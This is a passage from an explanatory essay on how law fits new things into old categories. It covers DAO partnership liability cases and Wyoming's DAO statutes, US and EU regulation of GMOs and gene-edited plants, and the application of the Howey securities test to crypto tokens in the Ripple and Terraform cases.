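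The court that heard the bZx case was apparently the first to examine a DAO's status under state law in any depth, according to the law firm Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*. bZx let users lend cryptocurrency and trade it with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran it through an LLC until August 2021, when they handed control to a DAO and dissolved the LLC. Kistner said publicly that if regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

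Three months later a hacker tricked one of the developers into opening an infected document, took their access keys, and stole about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but its users alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen users, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued for negligence. They argued that everyone who held the DAO's voting tokens was a partner and was liable for the loss.

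In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Larry Burns, a federal judge in San Diego, allowed the main claim to go ahead after a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The tokenholders could vote on how to run the business and could distribute the treasury among themselves, which was enough to allege a partnership. The defendants argued that unlimited liability for every tokenholder would radically expand partnership law. Burns answered that they had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or another form with limited liability. He allowed the claims against Kistner and two investment firms to go ahead, but dismissed those against two of the founders' companies because nobody had alleged that these companies held tokens or helped to run the DAO.

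The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, also accused the same organisation, by then renamed Ooki DAO, of running an illegal trading platform. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco entered a default judgment, again taking the regulator's factual allegations as true. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could break the law. The CFTC (2023) reported a penalty of $643,542, permanent trading bans and an order to shut down the website.

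A default judgment is usually weak evidence of how a court would rule in a contested case. This one is somewhat stronger because four cryptocurrency industry groups filed arguments against treating the DAO as an association, and Orrick considered and rejected their arguments. His order was against the DAO and did not make individual members pay. But in a separate settlement in 2022, the CFTC had found the two founders liable, as members, for the DAO's debts.

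A third case concerned Lido, a much larger DAO that pools people's cryptocurrency and earns fees by using it to help verify transactions. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued, claiming they were unregistered securities (a later section covers when tokens are securities). A company arguing Lido's side in court said that Lido was only software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido allegedly had a treasury and more than 70 employees and made decisions by vote, and he called these "the actions of an entity run by people".

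This was also a ruling on motions to dismiss. Chhabria found that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership, and that three investment firms could be partners in it. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens and reportedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and promised to take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its votes to approve a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

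The defendants objected that a partnership normally admits a new partner only if all existing partners consent, whereas anyone can buy a token. Chhabria replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, even an unspoken one, and that Lido's founders may have done so when they designed it. This considerably stretches a category that usually describes people who have chosen to work together, but it follows from a definition that ignores what the members intended.

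The bZx and Lido rulings differ on which token holders count as partners. In bZx, Burns treated anyone who held a token as a partner. In Lido, Samuels's narrower theory covered only holders with enough tokens to participate meaningfully, and Chhabria left the exact membership to be settled on the evidence. Under the narrower theory, someone with a few tokens is probably safe from liability, but a large holder has a reason to stay out of governance, which is awkward for an organisation that depends on its members to vote.

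### Wyoming's two DAO laws

A DAO can avoid much of this risk by registering. Wyoming passed a Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement in 2021, which Flow Lawyers' *Wyoming law* describes as the first in the United States. The law makes a registered DAO a type of LLC, so its members have limited liability. The DAO must publicly identify the software it uses, and that software must be changeable. As first enacted, the law allowed either the members or the software to manage the organisation. Delaware's 2026 proposal would similarly allow an AI agent to manage a company.

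The LLC form does not suit every DAO. By default, an LLC with several members is a partnership for tax purposes, so it has to report each member's share of the profit, which is difficult if the members are anonymous. If its tokens trade publicly, it may have to pay tax as a corporation instead under the 1987 rule.

In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which must have at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It can run a business and pay people for their work, but it cannot distribute profits to members as dividends. In return, it can own property and be sued in its own name, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they are members. Wyoming already had a law for ordinary unincorporated nonprofit associations in its *Business Statutes*, so both of its DAO laws adapted an existing form.

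California's legislature considered a similar law but did not pass it, according to *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?* A DAO with members in California can still organise under Wyoming law. Nouns DAO, which funds projects through auctions of digital art, adopted the nonprofit form in 2024, and the tokenholders of Uniswap, a large cryptocurrency exchange, voted to do so in 2025. These examples do not show that the form is widely used. A DAO that never registers still risks falling under the partnership rules.

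## Why did the United States fit genetically modified organisms into old laws while Europe wrote new ones?

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a plant, animal or microbe whose DNA has been changed in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Governments can base GMO rules on the finished organism's traits and intended use (*product-based* regulation) or on how it was made (*process-based* regulation).

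Whether a law regulates the process or the product matters most when two methods give similar results. Some of the oilseed rape grown in North America tolerates a weedkiller because developers inserted a bacterial gene. Other varieties tolerate a different weedkiller because breeders exposed plant cells to a chemical that causes random mutations. A process-based law can cover the first kind but not the second. A purely product-based law has to treat them alike, as Canada does by reviewing any plant with a sufficiently new trait.

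People usually call the American system product-based and the European one process-based. These labels accurately describe the principles each government announced, but are less accurate for the rules it applied.

### From laboratory guidelines to three agencies

American researchers first moved genes between species in the early 1970s. Some worried that an engineered bacterium might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment.

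The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone else but passed none.

At first the guidelines banned the release of engineered organisms into the environment. The NIH later relaxed the ban and approved a University of California field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. A federal judge stopped the test in 1984 because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. By then companies were also planning to sell engineered products, and the guidelines did not bind them.

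In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the field among agencies under existing laws. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pesticides and many microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food and drugs. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) describes the aim as protecting health and the environment while leaving room for innovation. The White House office also argued that existing laws would provide protection and certainty sooner than new ones.

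As a result, each US agency classifies the same organism for its own purposes. For example, the USDA treats maize that makes its own insecticide as a possible plant pest, the EPA as a source of pesticide and the FDA as a food.

### Food that needed no approval

American law requires the FDA to approve anything added to food unless experts generally recognise it as safe. In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would presume the DNA added to engineered crops was safe, since nearly all food contains DNA. It also expected that the proteins and other substances an added gene produced would usually resemble those already in food. A company therefore needed approval only if its crop contained something significantly different. Consulting the FDA beforehand was voluntary, and the company did not have to tell shoppers how it had made the crop.

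Companies could meanwhile patent engineered organisms. The Supreme Court had held in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), by five votes to four, that an engineered bacterium was patentable because it was unlike anything in nature. The same crop could be new enough to patent and ordinary enough to eat without review, which critics found suspicious. But both judgments can be right, because patentability depends on whether somebody invented the organism, and food regulation on whether it is likely to hurt anyone.

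A coalition that included scientists and religious leaders challenged the FDA's food policy in *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), producing internal documents in which agency scientists had questioned the presumption of safety. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the FDA. She held that the policy was not a binding rule, so it did not need formal public comment or an environmental review. She also found that doubts among lower-level officials did not make the agency's final decision unreasonable. Finally, she accepted the FDA's view that consumers' interest in a production method did not by itself make the method a "material" fact that a label must disclose.

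Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the FDA had acted lawfully on the evidence it had in 1992, not that every engineered food was safe. She relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which courts no longer apply.

Congress eventually created a new legal category for genetically modified food, but only for labeling. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, a July 2016 statute required the USDA to set a mandatory standard for disclosing "bioengineered" food. The USDA issued its rule in December 2018 but lost part of a court challenge in October 2025 and was planning amendments in the summer of 2026.

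### Plants as possible pests

The USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) had no statute about engineered crops, but the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957 let it control organisms that injure plants, such as insects, fungi and bacteria. To use this law on a crop, APHIS needed a reason to think the crop itself might be a pest.

The most common method of engineering plants used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours by inserting some of its own DNA into a plant's cells. Scientists remove the tumour-causing genes, put a useful gene in their place and let the bacterium deliver it, so the finished plant has no tumours. But under rules that APHIS issued in 1987, a plant counted as a possible plant pest if its developer had used a plant pest, such as *Agrobacterium*, to make it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment*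 (2024) notes that this rule covered most engineered plants at the time.

A developer needed a permit to move such a plant between states or grow it outdoors. In 1993 APHIS let developers of some crops send a notification instead. It also let them petition for "nonregulated status" by submitting extensive data to show that the plant posed no pest risk.

The American chestnut shows how odd the category could be. A fungus nearly wiped out the species in the twentieth century, and researchers in New York added a wheat gene to help the tree survive infection. They had to convince APHIS that the tree was not itself a pest. APHIS announced its decision in their favour on 28 August 2026, more than six years after they first petitioned (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*).

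Stretching the plant-pest category gave APHIS power over engineered crops but limited how it could use that power. In *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2013), opponents of a weedkiller-tolerant alfalfa feared that it would cross-pollinate with ordinary alfalfa and encourage resistant weeds. A federal appeals court held that plant pests do not cause these kinds of harm, so APHIS could not use its plant-pest powers to prevent them. APHIS maintains that it must deregulate a plant once it finds that the plant poses no greater pest risk than a suitable comparison plant.

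The category also left out plants developed without using plant pests. In 2011 APHIS told the garden company Scotts Miracle-Gro that it had no authority over a weedkiller-tolerant lawn grass, because the company had inserted the gene with a "gene gun" and used no DNA from plant pests. In 2016 it gave a similar answer about a mushroom that Pennsylvania State University researchers had edited to brown more slowly. Using a gene gun did not make the grass any safer. So although the Coordinated Framework was supposed to regulate products, the USDA's main test depended on the process used to make them.

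APHIS could have used a broader category, "noxious weeds". The Plant Protection Act of 2000 widened the agency's power over these weeds and defined them to include plants that harm farming, public health or the environment. But APHIS kept its weed rules separate and applied them to whole groups of plants, such as a species, so an engineered plant counted as a noxious weed only if its ordinary relatives did too.

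### A gene as a veterinary drug

The FDA had no law about engineered animals either. But American law defines "drug" to include any article, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The FDA reasoned that inserted DNA has this effect, so the DNA is the "new animal drug", and every animal that inherits it carries the drug in its cells.

Canadian researchers created the AquAdvantage salmon in 1989. It is an Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon and a genetic switch from another fish, the ocean pout, that keeps the gene active all year. It reaches market size in roughly half the usual time. Its developer, now called AquaBounty, opened a file with the FDA in 1995.

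| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The developer opens a file with the FDA |
| January 2009 | The FDA issues guidance explaining that it treats DNA added to animals as a drug |
| September 2010 | An FDA advisory committee discusses the salmon in public |
| December 2012 | The FDA publishes a draft environmental assessment |
| November 2015 | The FDA approves the salmon |
| January 2016 | The FDA blocks imports because Congress wants labelling rules first |
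| March 2019 | The FDA lifts the import block |
| 2021 | AquaBounty starts selling salmon raised in the United States |

The drug category made the process harder. Drug law is mainly about whether a product is safe and works as claimed, while the main worry about the salmon was that it might escape and breed with wild fish. Drug applications are also normally confidential, which made opponents more suspicious. But this delay had other causes too. The developer needed years to assemble its data, and politicians from Alaska, where wild salmon is a major industry, fought the approval.

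Judge Vince Chhabria, who later heard the Lido case, upheld the FDA's classification in 2019. In 2020 he ruled that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild, but he left the approval in place. AquaBounty stopped farming fish in 2024.

The FDA has not applied the category to every engineered animal. In 2003 it declined to regulate a fluorescent aquarium fish, although the added gene met the same definition of a drug. The agency said that people do not eat aquarium fish and that it saw no sign that this one threatened the environment more than unmodified fish do.

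### Why Europe wrote a new law

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), had no central agencies like the FDA and APHIS that could extend old statutes to genetically modified organisms. It mostly acted by passing laws that its member states then applied. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986, and West Germany was preparing one. Different national rules would have obstructed trade within the common market.

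Directive 90/220, adopted in April 1990, created a new legal category, the GMO, which it defined as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wanted to release or sell a GMO needed consent, which required an assessment of its environmental risks. If one country supported an application to sell a GMO and another objected, the decision moved to the European level. The directive exempted plants made by mutagenesis, a decades-old breeding method that uses chemicals or radiation to cause mutations.

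Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, attributes part of the difference to political culture. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she argued that American officials saw biotechnology mainly as a source of new products, while British officials thought the process of genetic engineering itself needed watching. Europeans' loss of trust in food regulators over "mad cow" disease, another common explanation, came too late to explain the directive of 1990, because British ministers did not admit until 1996 that the disease had probably spread to people. The loss of trust better explains what happened after that, since the first large shipments of engineered American soya reached Europe later that year.

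From October 1998 the Community approved no new GMOs for more than five years. No law imposed this moratorium, but in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Directive 2001/18 replaced the old directive in March 2001. It limited consents to ten years and required companies to monitor GMOs after release. Two regulations of 2003 added detailed rules on tracing and labelling, which applied even to cooking oil that was made from GMOs but contained no detectable modified DNA. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

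The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals, which breached the trade agreement on health and safety measures. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined, and ruled against bans in six countries because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments. The panel expressly did not decide whether GMOs were safe, whether they were "like" conventional products under trade law, or whether Europe could require approval before sale. Europe could keep its process-based category as long as it ran its approval procedure without undue delay.

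Approvals resumed, mostly for imported food and animal feed, but growing the crops in Europe remained much harder. The chemical company BASF first applied in 1996 to grow a potato with starch modified for industrial use. It received approval in 2010 and stopped selling the potato in Europe in 2012, and a court annulled the approval in 2013. Since then, the only engineered crop that European farmers have grown commercially is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

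### Gene editing and the European exemption

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen location, and the edited plant doesn't have to contain DNA from another species. The best-known method is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. Doudna has compared CRISPR to a scalpel, while others have compared older methods of adding genes to a blacksmith's hammer (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

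Gene editing can produce the same mutation in a plant as radiation does. European law exempted mutagenesis from its GMO rules, so breeders hoped that small edits would be exempt too. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued that they should not be in a challenge to France's rules, and a French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice agreed with the union in July 2018, in case C-528/16. It held that plants made by any kind of mutagenesis were GMOs, and that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. The court reasoned that newer methods might carry risks similar to those of adding foreign genes, so exempting them would defeat the directive's precautionary purpose. As a result, two plants with identical DNA could fall under different rules if their breeders had used different methods.

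This was difficult to enforce. The preamble to the EU's new regulation, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), cites a finding by the EU's network of GMO laboratories that no test can show whether a given DNA sequence came from editing, conventional breeding or nature. A dishonest importer could therefore sell edited crops as conventional ones with little risk of being caught.

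The European Commission published a study of the problem in April 2021 and proposed a new law in July 2023. The Parliament and the member states adopted it as Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It covers *targeted mutagenesis*, which changes DNA at chosen locations, and *cisgenesis*, which adds genetic material from plants that breeders could have crossed with the crop. The old GMO rules still apply to plants with genes from unrelated species and to all engineered animals and microbes.

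The regulation puts the plants it covers into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within set limits | All the others |
| Before release or sale | Authorities verify that the plant qualifies | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | Seeds and other planting material only | Full GMO labelling and tracing |
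| Can a country ban cultivation under GMO law? | No | Yes |
| Use in organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A plant made by targeted mutagenesis qualifies for category 1 only if each change is a substitution or insertion of up to 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or a deletion of any length. Each protein-coding sequence may contain at most three of these changes, and the whole plant may have up to 20 for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so its limit is 120.

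Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. The European Union justifies this partly by arguing that weedkiller-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". That reason concerns the product, but the exclusion still depends on the process, because it does not apply to a conventionally bred plant with the same trait.

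Both classes are intermediate categories. A category 1 plant follows most of the rules for conventional plants, but it must appear in a public database and organic farmers may not use it. A category 2 plant follows the GMO rules, but some of them are more flexible. For example, the amount of safety data required depends on the plant. The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old law still covers these plants while the Commission works out the details of verifying and authorising them.

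In a statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents of the law accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GMOs, objected to the idea that a plant with 20 genetic modifications could differ from its parent but still be "equivalent" to a conventional plant. Equivalence here means that conventional breeding could have produced changes of the same kinds and sizes. It does not guarantee that the particular combination has existed before, or that it is safe. But new varieties from conventional breeding come with no such guarantee either, and Europe lets farmers grow those without a GMO assessment.

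Breeders can also patent category 1 plants. The European Parliament notes that applicants must declare the relevant patents, and that the Commission will study how patents affect access to new varieties.

England changed its law before the EU did. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 removed "precision bred" organisms from the GMO rules if their genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding or natural processes. Regulations made in 2025 put the Act into practice for plants. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British government's environment and food department, says that the EU will regulate category 1 plants in a similar way. The English Act also provides a framework for animals. Shops in Scotland and Wales may sell precision-bred products from England, but farmers there may not grow the crops, and nobody can currently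 sell the products in Northern Ireland.

### America's failed replacement

Gene editing caused the opposite problem in the United States, where more and more engineered plants fell outside the plant-pest category. APHIS had announced in 2004 that it would reconsider its rules. It proposed new ones in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another version in January 2017 and withdrew it ten months later. Both proposals would have covered plants that might become noxious weeds. In 2017 APHIS warned that without this change some harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation".

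The rule APHIS finally issued in May 2020, known as SECURE, left out noxious weeds. Under SECURE, APHIS looked at the new trait and how it worked in the plant to assess whether that combination could make the plant a pest. The rule exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. APHIS considered these "unlikely to pose an increased plant pest risk" compared with conventionally bred plants, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology*. A new plant was also exempt if it repeated a combination of crop, trait and mechanism that APHIS had already cleared.

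Farming and food-safety groups sued, and Judge James Donato of the federal court in San Francisco annulled the rule on 2 December 2024. He found two main faults. APHIS had spent over a decade explaining why it should add noxious weeds to the rules, then left them out without addressing its own concerns. It had also justified the conventional-breeding exemption by assuming that conventionally bred plants pose acceptable risks. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had called that assumption "not scientifically justified", and APHIS had not responded.

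Donato found that the Plant Protection Act let APHIS decide whether to add noxious weeds, as long as it gave reasons. He also accepted its decisions to exempt combinations it had already cleared and to stop requiring field-test data. The 2002 study had argued against those decisions too, but this time APHIS had answered it, citing 30 years of its own risk assessments. Donato did not hold that product-based regulation was unlawful, so with a better explanation APHIS could perhaps have kept much of the rule.

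Donato's decision restored the old rules, but he did not apply it to plants already on the market. APHIS had exempted at least 99 new plants under SECURE, and he thought that undoing those exemptions would cause chaos. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* records that the agency restarted the old permit, notification and petition procedures between January and March 2025.

The USDA is now considering a much larger change. In May 2026 it asked the public whether engineered and conventional organisms differ in plant-pest risk and, if not, whether it should keep separate rules for them. One option is to move engineered organisms into its general plant-pest rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that in June APHIS also sent a narrower rule to the White House for review. That rule would exempt plants and microbes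 that the EPA already regulates, and products that the agency has already reviewed and deregulated.

The old system was still in use in November 2026, when APHIS announced a new petition for an engineered maize (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). So the United States still uses the basic structure of 1987, while the EU has adopted rules that depend much more on what is in the finished plant.

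### Approval times and costs

The American system did not consistently approve genetically engineered crops faster than the European one. *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) reports that American approvals took an average of 1,321 days up to 1997 and 2,467 days, or almost seven years, from 1998 to 2015. The European average from 1996 to 2015 was 1,763 days, or just under five years.

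These figures do not show that getting a crop approved was easier in Europe. The American count began with field trials, so it included years when developers were still testing their plants. The European count began with the application, and most European approvals covered only imports. The averages also leave out applications that companies withdrew and crops they never submitted.

More than 90 percent of the maize, soya and cotton planted in the United States is genetically engineered, while European farmers grow only one engineered crop, a type of maize planted mainly in Spain. Consumers, retailers and national politics account for some of this gap, so it can't all be attributed to Europe's process-based regulation. Canada and Argentina also grow engineered crops widely, though they have regulated them differently from the United States.

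Regulation is expensive under either approach. A 2022 survey by the consultancy AgbioInvestor for CropLife International, an industry group, put the cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at about $115 million, with more than a third of it spent on regulatory work. The figure comes from large companies that needed approvals in several countries, so we can't tell from it how much of the cost is due to either system. Costs this high help explain why big companies have concentrated on a few widely grown crops. A university improving a minor vegetable could rarely recover that much money.

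The number of exemptions under SECURE suggests that many developers will contact regulators when a short inquiry can replace a full review, though it does not show how many of those plants reached farms. Under the restored rules, APHIS reviews each new "transformation event" separately, so a developer who inserts a familiar gene into a familiar crop may need another petition if the gene lands at a different place in the plant's DNA.

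### Which approach is better?

Supporters of product-based regulation argue that the danger of a plant depends on its traits. Conventional breeding can produce harmful food too. American breeders released the Lenape potato in the 1960s, and authorities withdrew it after researchers found high levels of natural toxins. A process-based law would not have covered it, because it was not genetically engineered. Such a law may also require a costly review of a gene edit even when the same change could have happened naturally.

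The USDA adds that decades of reviewing engineered plants and microbes have not revealed "a materially different or distinct set of risks" compared with conventional ones. This is strong evidence about the kinds of crops it has reviewed most often, such as those that tolerate weedkillers or resist insects, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar traits. Developers also knew during this period that APHIS would examine many of their plants, which may have discouraged them from proposing riskier ones.

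There is a case for process-based regulation even if genetic engineering is not dangerous in itself. A regulator can find out how a plant was made before anyone knows all its effects, whereas a rule about traits requires predicting which traits will matter. New methods also let breeders make changes faster and in greater numbers, including some that conventional breeding could not achieve. The 2002 National Academy study partly supported both sides. It found that engineering creates no new categories of risk, but that it is still a useful and justifiable reason for an initial review.

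Some buyers also care how a crop was made, even if it is safe to eat. The farmers who challenged SECURE grew organic or non-engineered crops for these buyers, and expected to pay more to keep engineered pollen out or to find suitable seed. Labels and separation distances can address these concerns, but a safety test cannot. But labels are hard to enforce when no laboratory can identify an edited plant, so the EU will rely on a public database and seed labels for category 1.

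A regulator can use the process by which plants were made to decide which ones to screen, and then use their traits to decide how much review they need. The EU will do something like this from 2028 for plants made by the two techniques. It still has no equivalent for animals, which Regnault-Roger and colleagues count among the reform's main limitations. The American plant-pest rules also used process to decide what to review, but the choice of process made little sense, because the use of *Agrobacterium* was almost no guide to whether the finished plant was dangerous. APHIS relied on it mainly because the 1957 Act gave the agency power over pests.

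## Is a crypto token a security, a commodity, money or something new?

A crypto token is an entry on a blockchain that only the holder of a matching secret key can transfer. Depending on how its makers design and sell it, people may use it as a means of payment, a ticket, a vote in an organisation, a claim on a company or something to bet on.

Bitcoin, the first widely used token, started in January 2009. The White House had divided oversight of biotechnology among three agencies in 1986, but nobody did the same for crypto. Each American agency had to decide whether its own statute already covered tokens, and between 2013 and 2017 four concluded that it did.

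### Four agencies, four categories

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that fights money laundering, acted first. Its rules cover businesses that transmit money, including "value that substitutes for currency". In March 2013 FinCEN announced that companies exchanging bitcoin for dollars were money transmitters. They had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions, but people who only spent their bitcoin did not.

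A year later the IRS classified bitcoin and similar tokens as property for federal tax. Someone who buys a coffee with bitcoin therefore has to work out how much the bitcoin has risen in value since they acquired it and pay tax on any gain. Treating bitcoin as a foreign currency would have been easier for people making small purchases, since American tax law ignores gains of up to $200 when a traveller spends euros.

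The CFTC followed in September 2015 with a settled case against Coinflip, a small company that ran a bitcoin options platform. The Commodity Exchange Act defines commodities as wheat, cotton, other listed farm products and nearly everything else traded through futures contracts, except onions and cinema box-office receipts. The CFTC concluded that this definition covered bitcoin. But the agency writes rules only for futures, options and other derivatives. When people buy a commodity outright, it can generally act only against fraud and manipulation, so no federal agency supervised ordinary bitcoin trading the way the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises a stock exchange.

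In a July 2017 report, the SEC concluded that tokens sold by an organisation called The DAO were securities, though it brought no charges. The DAO had sold the tokens in 2016 for cryptocurrency worth about $150 million. Buyers were to share any profits and vote on which projects to fund, but a hacker took about a third of the money before any project began. The SEC thought the votes gave holders little real control, because people chosen by the founders decided which proposals reached a vote. Courts have since treated similar votes as a sign that a DAO's members are partners, so the same voting rights can carry different weight depending on the legal category.

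Most of these answers can coexist, because the law commonly classifies the same thing differently for different purposes. In 2013 a Texas man accused of running a bitcoin Ponzi scheme argued that nobody had invested money with him, because bitcoin was not money. The judge held that it was money for the purpose of securities law. Seven months later the IRS classified it as property for tax purposes, which did not conflict with the judge's ruling.

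The SEC's category, security, was harder to reconcile with the CFTC's category, commodity, because securities are subject to their own system of regulation. Anyone selling a security to the public must register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information, or qualify for an exemption. A platform where people trade securities must also register. If the seller breaks these rules, buyers can often demand their money back.

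### The orange grove test

The Securities Act of 1933 lists shares, bonds and other familiar investments as securities, along with the "investment contract", which it does not define. The Supreme Court defined the term in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, mostly to people from other states who knew nothing about farming. It also offered contracts under which a sister company would tend the trees, sell the fruit and pay the landowners a share of the profit. The Court held that the company was selling securities, even though the buyers received land.

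Under the *Howey* test, an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. The Court wanted a flexible definition so that promoters could not escape the law by inventing a kind of investment that the law did not list. SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) cites later cases in which judges applied the test to beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky. Selling someone a beaver with a promise to breed it at a profit can be a security, even though the beaver itself is not.

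The best-known case applying *Howey* to a token concerned XRP. Its developers created 100 billion XRP in 2012 and gave 80 billion to the company now called Ripple, which planned to help banks use XRP to move money between currencies. Ripple funded its work partly by selling XRP. In 2015 FinCEN fined the company $700,000, in part for selling XRP without registering as a money transmitter. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, alleging that its XRP sales were unregistered sales of securities.

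In a July 2023 ruling, Judge Analisa Torres of the federal court in Manhattan divided Ripple's transactions into groups and applied the test to each.

*An investment of money.* Hedge funds and other institutions had paid Ripple $728.9 million for XRP under written contracts, which met this element. Ripple had also given XRP, valued at $609 million, to employees and to developers who built software for it. Torres held that these people had not invested, because they had paid Ripple nothing.

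To decide whether there is a *common enterprise*, courts often ask whether the seller pools investors' money so that the investors gain or lose together. Ripple had pooled what the institutions paid and used it to build its business. Every XRP is identical, so if Ripple's work raised the price, each institution gained in proportion to its holdings.

Ripple had told institutions that it would find new uses for XRP and so increase demand. Some contracts also prevented them from reselling their XRP for a time. An investor might accept that condition, but it makes little sense for someone who needs XRP to make payments. Torres concluded that the institutions would have expected to profit from Ripple's efforts, and that Ripple had sold them securities.

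Torres reached the opposite result on $757.6 million of XRP that Ripple had sold through crypto exchanges. An exchange matches buyers and sellers anonymously, so these buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another trader. Since 2017, Ripple's sales had made up less than 1 percent of XRP trading. Many buyers may have hoped for a profit, but Torres ruled that the third element was not met because she did not think they could reasonably expect Ripple to use their money to earn it.

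This result protected professional investors, who could have insisted on seeing Ripple's accounts, but not the members of the public whom securities law mainly exists to protect.

### A second opinion after 18 days

Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, rejected Torres's distinction on 31 July 2023. He was hearing the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, which had designed a token called TerraUSD to stay at one dollar using software and a sister token, Luna. Both tokens collapsed in May 2022, destroying about $40 billion of market value. Terraform asked Rakoff to dismiss the case, relying on the Ripple decision.

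Rakoff answered that *Howey* does not distinguish between kinds of purchaser. Terraform had allegedly told everyone that its work would make the tokens more valuable, and a person who bought on an exchange had as much reason to believe this as one who bought from the company. That was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss, but in December 2023, after considering the evidence, Rakoff ruled that Terraform's tokens were securities. A jury found the company and its founder, Do Kwon, liable for fraud in April 2024.

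Rakoff has the better argument about the third element. Buyers' expectations depend on what the company has told them, and people can read a company's promises without knowing who is on the other side of a trade. Torres's point about anonymous sales seems more relevant to whether a buyer invested in Ripple's enterprise, since most of the money spent on XRP went to other traders. But she was ruling on Ripple's own sales, for which Ripple did receive the money.

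One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, so only a higher court could have settled the disagreement. The SEC appealed the part of the Ripple decision it had lost, and Ripple appealed the rest. By then Torres had imposed a $125 million penalty, far below the nearly $2 billion the SEC wanted, and ordered Ripple not to break the registration rules again.

The SEC changed its approach to crypto after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The SEC and Ripple agreed to reduce the penalty to $50 million and lift the order, but Torres refused to approve the changes in June because the two sides could not cancel a court's final judgment by agreement. Both sides dropped their appeals in August, so her ruling and the full penalty stand. After almost five years of litigation, no appeals court has decided whether Ripple was selling securities when it sold tokens on exchanges.

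### Was the old test clear enough?

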